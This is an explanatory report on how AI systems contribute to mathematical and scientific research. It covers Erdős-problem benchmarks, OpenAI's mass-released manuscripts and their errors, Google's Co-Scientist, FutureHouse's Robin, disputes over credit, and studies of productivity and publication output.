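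GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set with *N* below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof constructs larger and larger matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero, and uses them to build the sets. The model also wrote the whole argument in Lean.

People supplied the question and almost a century of partial results. Bloom chose the problem for a benchmark, and the benchmark's team provided the formal statement, the agent software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Nobody guided the model during its four attempts. Two succeeded, costing $405 and $1,384, and they appear to use essentially the same argument.

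People also had to work out what the proof meant. While trying to follow it, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural, and wrote a sketch for other mathematicians. The model's version doesn't show how large *n* must be before a given fraction becomes possible, though Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work could probably fix that.

People contributed more to the distance problem from May. The question was how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's model found arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, and one of them, Will Sawin, showed that δ could be 0.014.

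### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős was designed to measure how often models succeed, which announced successes like these don't show. Bloom picked 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal. Epoch AI, a research institute, then gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

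GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, which is not much for an important theorem. Astra also disproved the 1931 conjecture during this run, but Epoch AI didn't count the result because its $405 cost exceeded the limit.

Further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups brought Astra's total to five solutions. The attempts cost over $220,000 in all, which raised the average cost per solution to about $44,000. On the remaining problems, 172 completed attempts produced no solutions. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts but two others in only one attempt out of three, so luck also mattered, and a single failure is weak evidence that a problem is beyond it.

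The scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it. The scores also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and that many of these solutions came in a single release by OpenAI. That is impressive progress in two months, but it isn't comparable with Astra's score, because the solvers didn't work within a common budget.

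### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The success rate would be about 9 per cent if each family settled one problem, but some manuscripts claim only partial progress, and OpenAI hasn't published the problems the model failed to solve.

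According to one manuscript, the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that anyone who proved it would instantly win a Fields Medal.

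OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can run the model.

About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to the repository's own documentation, which *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites. The rest depend on human readers, and problems appeared almost at once:

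- Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on.
- OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts to repair proofs, claims, assumptions or citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes.
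- *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in every one of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. (The report comes from the tool's own developers.)

The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4 per cent) don't establish the error rate, because few of the others have been read carefully. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked for new techniques in 38 of the 372 families, but didn't run any of the Lean code and regards the judgements of novelty as provisional.

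By late November, the assessment of OpenAI's 700 AI-generated mathematical works was still incomplete. *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

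A later OpenAI claim shows why it matters what a theorem says as well as whether it is true. On 26 October the company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private while they checked it, and released it in November. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a critic's blog, notes that the assessments were mainly about whether the Lean code agreed with the written claims. The critic denies that the result solves half of the prize problem. He also objects to OpenAI's description of another part as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, since the construction has no Higgs field. A Lean proof can't settle that dispute, because Lean checks the proof and not the company's description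 of the result.

### Finding a proof and making one

GPT-5 found existing papers that solved ten Erdős problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that the model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on the website only means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

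Finding those papers was useful, because a model that finds a proof hidden in an old article under different terminology may save somebody months of work. But the theorem had already been proved, so the search made a known result easier to find without adding a new proof.

Many results fall in between, because a model can combine published ideas into a proof that nobody had written down. Human mathematicians do this all the time, but they are supposed to cite the ideas. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results produced by Astra. Scientific American reports that experts found two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially said that nobody had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Bloom still considered the ten results "big news", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and rated them above the distance problem.

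Typical AI results look less impressive in a random sample than in announcements. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures from recent preprints and gave them to OpenAI's models in up to three passes. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, at a median cost of under $2 per pass. Another instance of the same model accepted 84 per cent of these, but no expert checked them.

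Of the counterexamples that passed this review in the first two passes, the models classed about 60 per cent as standard examples that a specialist would try early on. Some seemed to depend on careless wording in the conjecture. One model refuted a conjecture with a one-point graph, and another used the trivial group, which has one element. Whoever posed such a conjecture would probably add "with at least two elements" and keep working on it. The counterexamples from the third pass usually needed more thought.

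Bloom makes a similar distinction among the Erdős problems that AI has solved. Many were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar techniques, but he calls the solutions to three famous ones, including the distance problem, a watershed. Experts can take a long time to judge how new an argument is, so a correct solution to an open problem doesn't by itself show how original the argument is.

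### How Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist makes hypotheses compete with each other because it can't use anything like Lean to check a biological idea. The preprint *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language and can attach papers. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, and another reviews them for errors and novelty. A ranking agent then runs a tournament that compares the hypotheses in pairs. For the strongest, a language model simulates a scientific debate before choosing a winner. Another agent combines or improves the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament. A final agent summarises recurring faults so that the others can avoid them.

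The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two hypotheses have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the expected chance that the first wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

With a 200-point lead, it should win about 76 per cent of the time. If the weaker one wins, its rating rises a lot, but if the favourite wins, the ratings change only a little.

The ratings come from a language model's comparisons of rival hypotheses, so a persuasive but false idea can rate highly. Google found that answers with higher ratings were more often correct on a set of difficult science questions. But those questions had known answers, and a hypothesis at the edge of a field may be harder to judge.

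### The Imperial College case

The system's best-known success concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria. A cf-PICI travels in a shell, as do phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. It makes its own shell but not the tail needed to inject its DNA into a new cell. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had reached very different species, since a phage usually infects only a few.

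The team had already found the answer in the laboratory but hadn't published it. The shells can attach to tails from various phages, and the tail determines which species they can enter. When the researchers gave Co-Scientist the question, it returned five hypotheses in about two days, and the top one matched their finding.

The unpublished result was probably not in anything the model had read. But *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the researchers had given the system their 2023 paper, which showed that cf-PICIs take phage tails to spread. At the time, the team assumed that the tails came only from phages in the same cell. The system therefore had to take one further step and propose that they could come from elsewhere. Penadés said that the pieces had already been published and that the system had put them together.

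It was still a good step, and the specialists had missed it for some time. But comparing the system's two days with the team's years is misleading, because the team spent much of that time establishing the facts the system was given and running experiments to show that the answer was right. The researchers also knew the answer when they wrote the question, so they knew which background was relevant. A scientist who doesn't yet know where to look may leave out the crucial paper.

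Predicting a result before anyone has done the experiment is a fairer test. Co-Scientist also suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, and Google's collaborators found that some of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. This is an early result, since many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients. It is better evidence than the Imperial case that Co-Scientist can make correct predictions, but the examples in the preprint are too selective to give a success rate.

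### Robin and ripasudil

FutureHouse's Robin took part in more stages of the work. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Robin*, applied the system to the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. Robin read the literature and suggested helping the cells behind the retina clear debris, a process that weakens in the disease. It also proposed a laboratory test for this and a ranked list of drugs to try.

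People carried out the experiments on cultured cells. Robin analysed their data and found that the cells cleared more debris when given Y-27632, a drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then proposed measuring which genes the drug affected. The researchers did so, and the analysis pointed to a gene involved in moving fats out of cells. In a second round of drug tests, the strongest candidate was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

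Robin proposed the hypotheses, chose the experiments and analyzed the results. People chose the disease, did the laboratory work and decided that the results were trustworthy enough to continue. The second round matters because Robin used data from the first to choose better drugs, which a system that only reads papers can't do.

Robin's new contribution was to propose ripasudil for the dry form of macular degeneration, because it might help retinal cells clear debris. Researchers already knew ripasudil as an eye drug, and Zandi and colleagues had linked ROCK to macular degeneration through immune cells in 2015. A clinical trial would need to test whether the drug helps patients, but it is a convenient candidate because doctors already have experience of its safety in the eye.

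### Anthropic's enzyme claim

Outsiders can roughly reconstruct who did what with Co-Scientist and Robin. That is harder in the dispute over an enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026. Reuters reported the company's account in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, *The New York Times* reported the objection of a Copenhagen group that says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

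The two accounts disagree more about credit than about biology. The enzyme system may well be real, and Claude may have contributed something useful, even if the Copenhagen group had already made the central findings. A literature search wouldn't settle who deserves credit, because it would miss unpublished findings. The best evidence would be dated records of what the group had established, what it had told Claude, and what other information Claude had when it contributed.

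OpenAI faced a similar complaint over Navier–Stokes from Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on the problem. They alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the case raises the question of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished work. Until that is clear, a scientist with a valuable unpublished result has good reason to keep dated notes.

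### Novices in a real laboratory

In the cases so far, the people doing the laboratory work were experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only ordinary internet resources. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from genetic material. The researchers were concerned about biosecurity, since a model that teaches laboratory skills to students could also teach them to someone dangerous.

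The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). This difference is not by itself evidence of an effect, but with so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate one.

Results on the individual tasks were a little more favourable to the models. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference or even made success less likely.

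The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable, or about people with more practice using them. Some of the difficulty was presumably manual, since a better model can explain how to keep a culture sterile, but the novice still has to do it. Only a new trial could show how much that limits the benefit of current models.

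### Four questions to ask about a claimed discovery

In a 2026 lecture summarised by Adamczewski and Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao described several weaknesses in the evidence for AI's mathematical achievements. He said that developers announce successes but not failures, often don't disclose the cost, and leave it unclear how much people helped or how much of the solution had already been published. Claims in any field can be checked for the same weaknesses. Suppose an agent tells the microbiologist that her bacterium survives by trapping copper in granules inside the cell, and she wants to know whether this is a discovery.

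To check whether the finding is new, she should search under several names for the granules, read the papers the agent used, and ask a specialist. If someone has already described the same granules in a related species, the agent has applied a known mechanism to a new case. That is worth less than discovering the mechanism but may still be worth publishing.

The claim depends partly on who framed the problem. If she mentioned that the cells showed dark spots under the microscope, she supplied a large part of the answer. Anyone judging the claim needs the full record of what she typed and attached, because the final reply won't show it.

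A picture of copper-filled granules would show only that they exist. To test whether they keep the bacterium alive, the researcher would have to stop the cells from making them and measure whether the cells still tolerate copper. Ideally, another laboratory would then repeat the experiment.

**How many attempts failed?** Suppose a researcher tests ten of the agent's explanations, all of them wrong, and each test has a 10 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks right is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so she should repeat any successful test before believing the result. In mathematics, one valid proof establishes a theorem even after 4,000 failed attempts, though the failures do show how many attempts the next proof is likely to take.

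## Does the help make science faster or better?

Language models probably save researchers time on many tasks, and researchers who use them seem to publish somewhat more papers. There is much less evidence that scientists as a whole learn more each year as a result.

Time saved, papers published and knowledge gained are different measures, and an increase in one may not lead to an increase in the next. If an agent writes the microbiologist's curve-fitting code in ten minutes instead of an afternoon, it saves her time. If she spends the afternoon writing up an older dataset, she may publish an extra paper. Science gains knowledge only if that paper contains something true that other biologists didn't already know.

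### METR's developer trials

People often misjudge how much time AI saves them. The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. It studied experienced programmers, whose work overlaps with the coding that many scientists do.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Listing the tasks first mattered because AI can inflate looser measures of output, for example by writing longer code that does the same job.

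The tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 per cent. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20 per cent.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude models from the first half of 2025 in an editor called Cursor, which fewer than half of them had tried before. They also knew their projects very well, so they may have had less to gain than a biologist who programs once a month. The more lasting finding is that they misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

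In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial. It began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time and the new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided. If AI would cut five of a developer's ten one-hour tasks to 54 minutes each and the other five to 12 minutes each, it would save her 45 per cent of her time overall. But if she submitted only the first five, the measured saving would be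 10 per cent. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than measured, but the trial can't show by how much.

Time savings can also overstate how much more valuable the work becomes. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimate of the increase in their work's value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. One likely reason is that people take on tasks because AI makes them quick. An agent could spend an hour building the microbiologist an interactive dashboard that would have taken her a week, but she would never have spent a week on it.

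These are still self-reports, and only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR (2026) separately analysed records from seven of its technical staff and estimated that Claude Code sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The analyst treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true gain in productivity is substantially lower. The gap can also be large for a whole company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before.

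### From faster tasks to faster projects

A project speeds up less than its fastest stage because the other stages still take time. Suppose reading and writing take 40 per cent of a project, coding takes 20 per cent and experiments take 40 per cent. (These shares are only illustrative, and real ones vary widely between fields.) If AI makes reading and writing twice as fast and coding three times as fast, but leaves the experiments unchanged, the project takes

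0.40/2 + 0.20/3 + 0.40 = 0.67

of its original time, so it goes 1.5 times as fast. If checking the model's work costs another 5 per cent of the original time, the total rises to 0.72 and the project goes about 1.4 times as fast. Even if reading, writing and coding became free and instant, with nothing to check, the experiments would still take 40 per cent of the original time. The project could then go at most 2.5 times as fast.

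Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. It implies that speeding up an already fast stage saves little time overall. Ignoring the time spent on checking, making coding six times as fast instead of three would raise the overall speed-up from 1.5 to about 1.6. Making the experiments just a quarter faster would raise it to 1.7.

The calculation assumes that the stages happen one after another, but a scientist can write one paper while the cultures for the next are growing. If her working hours limit her output, the calculation should use each stage's share of those hours, excluding time spent waiting. Her output of papers could then rise by a factor of more than 1.5, even though each project still takes nearly as long from start to finish.

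Software companies already face a similar bottleneck. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a study of more than 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that edit code alongside the developer led to 741 per cent more lines of code and 65 per cent more proposed changes, but only 20 per cent more software releases. The researchers attribute the gap to the later stages of development, which still depend on people. In science, the equivalent stages include laboratory work and peer review.

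### Do people who use language models publish more?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the best-known study of AI and research output. It analysed 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024.

To detect model use, they compared word frequencies much as Liang and colleagues had done, using abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5 as the sample of model writing. If an abstract looked enough like the rewritten ones, they classed its author as an adopter from that month on. They compared changes in adopters' output with changes in the output of similar authors whose abstracts the detector never flagged. They left out the core fields of AI research, where output was growing rapidly anyway.

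After authors adopted language models, their output rose by an estimated 36.2 per cent on arXiv, 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent on SSRN, relative to non-adopters. The increase was larger for authors with Asian names. Among those working at Asian institutions, it ranged from 43.0 per cent on arXiv to 89.3 per cent on bioRxiv. Among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 23.7 per cent on arXiv to 46.2 per cent on SSRN. We would expect this if models mainly help people who write slowly in English, although a name is only a rough guide to someone's first language.

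Kusumegi and colleagues did not claim that the models caused the increase. The detector misses authors who heavily edit a model's text, and it doesn't identify which co-author used the model. More importantly, people choose when to start using a model, and a backlog of papers may lead them to do so, as with the coding agents in Anthropic's survey.

### The quiet month before adoption

Another problem is that the way the study dated adoption can produce an apparent rise in output even if the detector flags papers at random, as Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*.

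Suppose the detector has a 15 per cent chance of flagging any paper, whoever wrote it, and an author posts two papers a month on average. The more papers she posts in a month, the more likely it is that at least one is flagged; with five papers, the chance is 56 per cent (1 − 0.85⁵). The month before her first flagged paper contains no flagged papers, so it is more likely to be a month in which she posted few papers. If her monthly total follows a Poisson distribution, she will have posted only 1.7 papers in that month on average. The study used that month as its baseline. Her later months average two papers, so her output appears to have risen by 18 per cent when her average hasn't changed.

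Renault and colleagues then repeated the analysis with real arXiv data. Using a detector like the original one, they found an average rise equivalent to about 43 per cent. But the rise was about 45 per cent when they treated the ordinary words "data", "paper" and "find" as signs of adoption, and about 35 per cent when they flagged papers at random. When they applied the detector to the years before ChatGPT, the rise was about 12 per cent.

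Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that this bias exists but argue that it accounts for only part of the increase. They point out that random flags fall more often on authors who write a lot, and these authors are also more likely to be real adopters. A random test can therefore pick up some of the real change. They also tried several comparisons that avoid or allow for the bias:

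| Comparison | Extra output among adopters |
|---|---|
| Original estimate for arXiv | 36% |
| Output in early 2024 against early 2022, for authors flagged in 2023 | 17–25% |
| Excess over random flags at the same rate | 13–20% |
| Against authors not yet flagged, including future adopters | 7% |

The ranges depend on how much AI-like wording an abstract needed before the detector flagged it. The comparison between 2022 and 2024 has no control group, so it could include growth in submissions that would have happened anyway. The 7 per cent estimate is the most cautious, because some authors in the comparison group later adopted models, which would make any benefit look smaller.

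Even after this criticism, adopters seem to have posted more preprints, but a rise of 7 to 25 per cent is easier to defend than the original 36 per cent or more. None of the new comparisons solves the problem that people choose when to adopt. All the data also predate the coding and research agents of 2025 and 2026, whose effects could be larger.

### Polished prose and quality

Editors and readers have long treated polished writing as a sign of careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still is. They scored each abstract's complexity from the length of its sentences and words, then checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

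More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference showed the same reversal. This is probably because sophisticated prose used to take effort and knowledge of the field, whereas a model can now write that way about any result.

This shows that a busy editor can no longer use the writing as a shortcut for judging a paper. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on authors' reputations and universities instead, which would hurt some of the same people whom the models help with English. The finding doesn't show that AI makes papers worse, because an author with a weak result might rely more on a model, and publication within 18 months is a crude measure of quality.

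Experiments avoid the bias that arises when researchers choose for themselves whether to use AI, but few have been done in real research. In the largest, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly chose about half of 31,020 arXiv preprints from early 2024 and emailed their authors AI-generated feedback. Within a month, these authors had posted 12.55 per cent more revised versions than those who were sent nothing.

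In absolute terms, this is an increase of 0.005 revisions per paper, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. The number is small partly because few authors revise a preprint in any given month and many may never have opened the email. The effect was concentrated among early-career authors and those outside English-speaking countries, who may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments. Wang and colleagues also saw tentative signs that authors changed the substance as well as the wording. But the email itself may have reminded some authors to revise, and the experiment didn't measure whether the papers improved.

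*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found no clear difference in quality between research proposals by people working with AI and proposals by people working with another person. Expert judges scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.04 points higher on average, with a plausible range from 0.31 points lower to 0.40 points higher. An AI that matched a human collaborator would still be useful to a scientist who doesn't have one.

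### Why saved time may not go into better papers

*The unintended consequences of large language models* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that when AI does the tedious work, researchers can end up spending less time on the interesting part. Many researchers hope for the opposite. The paper assumes that the AI makes no additional mistakes and costs nothing, so the result doesn't depend on the technology's flaws.

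In the model, each project starts with a discovery phase of length *s*, after which the researcher learns the project's potential value, *v*, and either abandons or develops it. Development consists of required work, *a*, such as making figures and formatting references, and discretionary work, *b*, such as follow-up experiments and extra statistical checks. She obtains a share *z*(*b*) of the potential value, with diminishing returns to *b*, and chooses *b* to maximise the average value she produces per unit of time over many projects.

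That average, λ, is also the opportunity cost of her time, because it is what she could produce by starting something else. She should keep improving a paper until the gain from a little more work falls to that level:

*v* × *z*′(*b*) = λ

Here *z*′(*b*) is the rate at which further work improves the paper. When AI shortens the discovery phase or the required work, the researcher can produce more per month, so λ rises. She then gives up more output with each extra week of polishing, so she stops sooner.

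For example, suppose every project has the same potential value, and *b* months of discretionary work obtain a share 1 − e^(−*b*) of it. Discovery and required work together take three months. The table shows her best choice at the start and after two different kinds of AI help:

| | Discretionary work | Share of value obtained | Time per paper | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.7 months | 83% | 4.7 months | 2.1 |
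| Discovery and required work take one month instead of three | 1.1 months | 68% | 2.1 months | 3.8 |
| Discretionary work goes twice as fast | 1.1 months | 89% | 4.1 months | 2.6 |

In the second row, she publishes 2.2 times as many papers, but each is less thorough, so their total value is only 1.8 times as high. In the third row, AI speeds up the discretionary work and her papers become more thorough, which is the exception Duede and colleagues identify. A model that helps her run more robustness checks should improve the paper, while one that only formats her references may make it worse.

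AI also affects which projects a researcher publishes. If it speeds up discovery, she can be pickier, because she can find another project sooner. If it speeds up the work required to publish, she will publish some weaker results that weren't worth writing up before.

Science can still gain overall, as it does in the example, where total value rises. But the model doesn't count the time reviewers and readers spend on the extra papers. It also assumes that institutions don't change, as Duede and colleagues acknowledge. If journals responded by demanding more checks, some of the discretionary work would become required. The model explains how incentives could push researchers towards less thorough papers, but it isn't evidence that this has happened.

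### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

More papers would add less to knowledge if they all covered the same few topics, a concern raised in a January 2026 study in *Nature*. Its 2024 preprint, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, reports that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers, receive 4.84 times as many citations and become team leaders 1.37 years earlier.

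Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) describes a team that searched 41.3 million papers published since 1980 and identified almost 310,000 that used AI. In a sample of 10,000 papers, half of which used AI, the AI papers covered a range of topics almost 5 per cent smaller than the others and were more tightly clustered around particular problems. The team suggests that AI draws researchers towards questions that already have plenty of data.

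This finding is mostly about older kinds of AI. The study covers machine learning and deep learning as well as language models, and it misses AI use that a paper doesn't mention. It would count a chemist who trained a neural network in 2016, but probably not one who asked ChatGPT to tidy her introduction. The study also couldn't fully establish cause and effect, so the large differences in output and citations may partly reflect which scientists take up AI.

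By contrast, *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists published in a wider range of fields after ChatGPT's release. The study followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedical fields. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025. In 2025, 35.5 per cent published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4 per cent in 2022. Both figures were well above what earlier trends would have predicted.

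Kusumegi and colleagues also found signs of broader reading. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books there 26.3 per cent more often, relative to people who came from Google, and opened newer and less-cited papers. Authors who adopted language models were also 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average 0.38 years newer.

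Each scientist can explore more widely while science as a whole becomes narrower. Suppose ten scientists each write one paper a year, each on a different topic. The next year, each writes one paper on their usual topic and another on a new technique, which is the same for all ten. Each scientist now covers two topics instead of one, but half of that year's papers are about the same technique. So the *Nature* study and the results for individual scientists can both be right.

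Some disagreement remains, because Zheng and colleagues also found that papers in major fields became more evenly spread across topics after 2022. But they compared papers from different periods, whereas the *Nature* study compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't. Papers that use AI could be more clustered than others while the literature as a whole spreads out for other reasons.

It isn't clear how much language models have contributed to the recent broadening of scientists' work. Those whose papers showed the strongest signs of AI writing already worked across more fields than their peers before 2023. The gap widened afterwards, so the models may have helped curious people explore further, but Zheng and colleagues don't claim that they did.

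### Has science changed since 2022?

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics and the health and life sciences. Most of the trends it measured changed little when language models arrived.

The team measured the diversity of topics by calculating how much the technical terms in pairs of papers overlapped. Diversity stayed flat in mathematics and physics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before 2022, as researchers converged on areas such as deep learning. In the health and life sciences, diversity seemed to drop sharply after 2022, but much of the apparent drop came from the growing use of standard statements about licences, data and authors' contributions. When the team removed 105 terms associated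 with these statements, the decline largely disappeared.

This measure could miss the kind of change that Zheng and colleagues found. Two randomly chosen papers share very few technical terms, so the average overlap may barely change when a biologist publishes her first paper in engineering. The study that used this measure also found some changes after 2022, such as faster growth in the size of computer science teams in Asia and in the number of references in biomedical papers.

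Studies disagree most clearly about language. Bekkerman and colleagues found that 796 of 14,484 common words surged after 2022 and 199 declined, but consider the overall effect on scientific vocabulary negligible. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) examined features of style, such as dashes and word length. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the trend changed more in November 2022 than at any of the earlier dates the study tested. Many of these features were already changing in the same direction, so language models probably accelerated existing trends. Both results make sense if the style of scientific papers has changed noticeably but most of their words, and perhaps their ideas, have not.

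Papers from 2025 are also a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 will do, because many describe projects that began a year or more earlier, before researchers had capable agents. Knowledge can also improve in ways that none of these measures would detect, because a correct explanation of an old problem may use the same vocabulary as the many incorrect ones.

### Fewer people on each task

Research teams seem to be dividing their work differently. Bianchini and Coroama found that in papers from *PLOS ONE*, fewer authors now share each task, especially in new teams. Zheng and colleagues similarly found, in 137,120 papers with several authors, that after 2022 authors reported narrower sets of roles and had fewer roles in common with their co-authors. The two studies partly draw on the same publisher's papers, so they are not fully independent.

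Zheng and colleagues also found that in 2025 the average author's collaborators came from 5.2 fields, more than the 4.4 that earlier trends predicted. This makes it unlikely that language models are simply replacing specialists. But among authors whose papers showed the strongest signs of AI writing, the breadth of their own research depended less on the range of fields their collaborators came from. Some of them may be using a model to learn enough of another field's methods to work in it without a partner.

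Neither study measured whether the new division of labour affects research quality. It could save a lot of time, since colleagues often duplicate each other's work, but that duplication also helps catch mistakes. If the microbiologist analyses her growth data alone with an agent, there may be no colleague who knows the code well enough to notice that it dropped four cultures.

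## Who pays for research models, and what do they want improved?

Drug companies seem to be the customers AI developers most want for their research products. Universities and individual scientists pay too, but many academics get free or discounted access. Governments fund AI for science as national policy, and investors pay for much of the development, hoping for later profits. Most of the evidence comes from sellers' announcements, so it is easier to identify these buyers and funders than to find out what they spend or gain.

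### The main products

By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had five main offers for researchers:

| Product | Launch | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Life Sciences | October 2025 | Connects Claude to laboratory software and databases | Claude's website and Amazon's cloud marketplace |
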